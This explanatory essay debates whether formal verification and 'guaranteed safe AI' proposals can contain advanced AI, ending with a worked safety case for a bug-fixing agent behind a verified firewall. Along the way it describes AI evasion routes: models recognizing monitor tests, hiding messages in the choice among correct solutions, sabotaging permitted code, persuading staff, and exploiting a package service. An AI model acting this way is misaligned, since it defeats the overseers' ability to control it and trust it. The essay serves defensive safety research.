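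OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activations as an alternative to chain-of-thought monitoring. Such a monitor could be useful without a formal definition of belief, but developers would have to estimate its error rate from tests, and the estimate may be too low if the monitored model recognizes the tests.

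## The dispute over whether formal verification can reach these hazards

Some researchers think a large model's weights are the wrong thing to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want powerful AI to act on the world only through software and hardware that come with machine-checkable proofs of safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar arrangement with three parts. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a verifier shows that the outputs meet the specification according to that model.

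The argument has four premises:

- People can specify the harms exactly.
- They can model the part of the world where the harms would occur.
- AI can find the proofs.
- Engineers can build systems in a way that makes proofs possible.

If all four are true, the AI's intelligence and intentions stop mattering, because even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is enough. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is right for a computer that the axioms describe completely, but not where the description has gaps. For example, if the axioms don't specify whether a server is connected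 to the internet, nobody can prove from them that an agent confined to the server is offline, even if the cable is unplugged.

### Specifying the harms

Tegmark and Omohundro would start with requirements that are easy to write, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They leave the requirement "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. They want people to stay in charge of specifications, with help from AI.

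Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the later requirements are hard to meet. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, and a rule against advice that it *believes* to be harmful would need a way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm, and a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, can fail once a system optimizes for it, for example by making complaints hard to file.

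One remedy is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts. Engineers can require that a self-driving car not hit pedestrians, even though nobody can define exactly how a pedestrian looks to a camera. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people want, only which states a system may enter in a particular setting.

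Ammann recommends these remedies for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety in it. This is a large concession, since misuse uplift and deception mostly reach people through text.

Ammann does propose a defense against one form of deception, in which an untrusted AI hides a message in its choice among several correct solutions. If 1,024 solutions are acceptable, the choice can carry ten bits of information. She suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This would work for a question like "What is the largest prime below 1,000?", where the only correct answer is 997, but few requests to an office assistant have a unique answer.

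### Modelling the world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone still has to show that a world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time examining the threats directly. Andrew Dickson, another critic whom Ammann quotes, gives the example of the Perseverance lander on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

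Ammann replies that a model can be inexact and still sound. For example, a model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way, by allowing a set of behaviours for each person. The verifier would then have to show that the specification holds for all the behaviours allowed.

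As with interval bounds, a wide enough range is always sound but may prove nothing. No reply is provably harmless if the model allows that a person might do anything after reading it, and ruling out some reactions requires evidence that people never have them. One reader of Ammann's post proposed assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than N bits, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for N. Another commenter, Hatfield-Dodds, called the claim that such models could be both sound and informative "risible". This is too strong for engineered systems, because the proof about the €100 budget was both sound and informative, but nobody in the exchange gave a counterexample involving human psychology.

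The two sides also disagreed about DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro had imagined synthesis machines that would not operate without a proof of safety, which Hatfield-Dodds said would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied, in a comment on Ammann's post, that they had never meant for the machine to work out which sequences are safe. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would verifiably refuse all others. The 2023 paper is more ambitious, because it also proposes that AI design tools produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". The narrower version is far more practical because the board would decide which sequences are safe, and the proof would only have to show that the machine follows the list.

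*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues consider current physics accurate enough for today's AI systems. The more immediate difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity also depends on facts about human cells, which someone has to measure.

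They propose including the model's possible errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is only 37%. With ε = 0.000001, it is 99.9%. The formula is simple, but ε has to be estimated from evidence about the world, which is hard if an agent looks for situations in which the model is wrong.

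A second defence is to monitor the running system and switch to a backup when observations depart from the model used in the proof. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But even a real guarantee would depend on the model being accurate, and the monitor tests that assumption.

Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller stays in charge only while a simpler one could still bring the system back to safety. For example, an AI could steer a delivery robot towards a staircase as long as the simple controller still had room to brake. The verifier then has to check only a few steps ahead. This works for harms that build up gradually and that a backup can prevent, but it doesn't help after an agent has emailed a secret or a user has read harmful instructions.

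Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. But a proof of safety has to cover every plan the system might try, which requires more prediction than an attacker needs to make one plan work.

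### Finding proofs and building provable systems

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that nobody can usefully verify the weights of even a small language model with a few billion parameters. His opponents largely agree. Omohundro says that verifying transformers directly is unlikely to be practical, and Ammann says the guarantees concern the formal world model instead. In Omohundro's version, the network's computation is unrestricted, but it must submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification. A small program called a gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if it fails.

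Tegmark and Omohundro went further in 2023, expecting that the most powerful deployed systems would not be neural networks. They argue that a network is good at learning, but once it has learned an algorithm, ordinary software can run that algorithm just as well. AI could therefore write the software directly or use mechanistic interpretability to extract it from the network. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The results so far support his doubts, since compact proofs required people to devise a new argument for each kind of network.

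The gatekeeper avoids this difficulty, but it still requires finding a proof for every action, and the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that dividing a proof into parts greatly reduces the search. A proof that takes 40 yes-or-no choices has 2^40, or about a trillion, possibilities, but splitting it into two independent halves of 20 choices leaves 2^20 + 2^20, or about two million. They also note that people who write good programs usually have an argument for why each part works, which provides a natural way to divide the problem.

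Dickson accused the optimists of expecting proofs that failure rates are zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can include probabilities of harm. The accusation fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of what is "provably impossible", better than it fits Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), who accept proved bounds on probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept some estimates that converge on the right bound only as computing time grows without limit. Such an estimate isn't a certificate until someone can show how close it is to the right bound after a finite time.

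A system built to be safe can also become part of an unsafe one. Hatfield-Dodds notes that anyone can turn an AI tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Omohundro replies that gatekeepers must therefore protect the infrastructure that agents act on. Tegmark and Omohundro would even support a global standard under which powerful chips run only software that has a safety proof, though whether governments and manufacturers would adopt one is a political question.

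### What faster provers can and can't change

With some of these obstacles, people know what they want to prove, but proving it takes too much skilled labour or computing time. Others concern the specification or the world model, where people don't know what statement to prove or whether its assumptions are true.

| Obstacle | Would a faster prover help? |
|---|---|
| Proving that a large piece of software meets a known specification | Yes |
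| Replacing old software with a verified version | Yes, once someone has established what the old software was meant to do |
| Computing tight bounds for attention | Sometimes, although the worst cases are provably hard |
| Showing that a world model matches reality | No, this takes measurement |
| Defining harm, uplift or deception | No |
| Choosing an acceptable level of risk | No, this is a decision for society |

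Formal proofs are becoming easier to produce. Ammann reports that language models' success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a year. In early 2025 Omohundro expected AI that proves theorems and writes verified software to become widely available soon. Tools like *Tether*, in which a language model writes the proofs, could extend the budget proof from a toy wrapper to a real payment system with thousands of lines of code, but they wouldn't detect that the specification omitted the bank's fees.

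The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a publicly funded British body, has changed its plans because of this progress. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led before Ammann took over, had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop the AI capabilities its approach needed. In November 2025 ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped the selection shortly before applications closed, because it now expected many of those capabilities to arrive soon "by default". According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme put its effort into a different technical area, which includes a language for writing world models. It has since turned towards applications, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

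ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, including systems that contain AI agents. Specifications for software and hardware are comparatively easy to write. If the projects succeed, they will show that such proofs have become practical to produce, but not that anyone can specify deception.

Ammann expects AI assistants to help with specifications too, by suggesting parts of a model and looking for cases its writers overlooked. Dickson replies that there is much less evidence for this kind of help than for help with proofs, and that it may come only from systems so capable that they are already dangerous. Dalrymple himself sounded less hopeful in January 2026. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he said the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems was unlikely to arrive in time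 given the economic pressure, and that the next best thing was to "control and mitigate the downsides".

### A certificate for one claim in a safety case

The two sides disagree less about practical work than their papers' titles suggest. Hatfield-Dodds calls formal verification an important part of a portfolio of methods. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a portfolio, and think verified kill switches or sensors would be worth having even if their larger ambitions fail. On this view, a certificate supports one claim in a safety case, and other evidence connects that claim to the hazard.

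Suppose a company uses an agent to fix bugs in its software. The company wants to argue that the agent is unlikely to cause serious harm to outsiders this year. It has a verified firewall, with a proof that

for every sequence of actions by the agent, each connection leaving the sandbox goes to the code repository or the package server

The proof holds however capable or deceptive the agent is. To get from there to the conclusion, the company needs several more claims.

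| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The firewall permits only those two destinations | Proof |
| The running firewall and its settings are the verified ones | Cryptographic checks, inspection |
| The hardware behaves as the proof assumes, and there is no other way out | Testing, inspection |
| Neither server passes the agent's requests on to other computers | Audit, or a second proof |
| Code that the agent writes does no serious harm when the company runs it elsewhere | Review, testing |
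| The agent can't persuade staff to act for it | Experiments, monitoring, training |
| Nobody changes the list of destinations without a new check | Access controls, company procedures |

The fifth claim, which is easy to miss, concerns the code that the agent writes. The agent's job is to write code that leaves the sandbox through the repository, so it could cause harm through a connection it is permitted to use. The firewall cannot distinguish a repair from sabotage. If reviewers rely on the agent's own account of what its code does, the safety case still depends on the agent's honesty.

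Some invented figures show how much the proof contributes. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of serious harm without a firewall at 1.2% from direct attacks over the network, 0.6% from harmful code and 0.2% from misled staff. The total is at most 2%. If there is a 5% chance that one of the firewall proof's assumptions is false, and this is independent of whether the agent attacks, the new bound is

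0.05 × 1.2% + 0.6% + 0.2% = 0.86%

The certificate removes more than half of the estimated risk. But even a perfect firewall would leave 0.8%, so the next improvement should be to code review. The calculation may also overstate the reduction, because a capable agent might cause an assumption to fail, as OpenAI's agents did when they exploited the package service, or might switch to harmful code once the network is closed.

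The same certificate would do little about misuse uplift from a chatbot, because a user who reads dangerous instructions over a permitted connection can carry them out without the model contacting another computer.

### Checking a proof and judging its specification

Proofs are unusually useful to overseers who know less than the system they oversee, because a proof can be easier to check than to find. Finding two factors of 8,051 by hand is hard, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. Tegmark and Omohundro say that people likewise don't have to find, read or understand a proof written by a powerful AI. They need to understand the specification and trust the proof checker, which can be very small. One checker for a large library of mathematics is 300 lines long.

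Dalrymple and colleagues think formal proofs could help parties that don't trust one another, such as rival states, because each could check the same proof. Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, and agrees that people would also have to trust the hardware.

The weaker assessor still has to judge whether the specification is the right one, and a proof checker can't help with that. Software can provably satisfy a specification for a useless reason. For example, if the specification requires a manager's approval for every deletion recorded in the log, software that never records deletions satisfies it.

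The risk is greater if the AI being overseen also drafts the specification, because it may understand the gaps better than its reviewers do. Ammann therefore doesn't want to automate world modelling completely, and hopes to keep the models readable by human experts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI find cases where two candidate specifications give different results. A reviewer who can't follow a thousand lines of logic might still be able to decide whether an agent that deletes files without logging them should pass.
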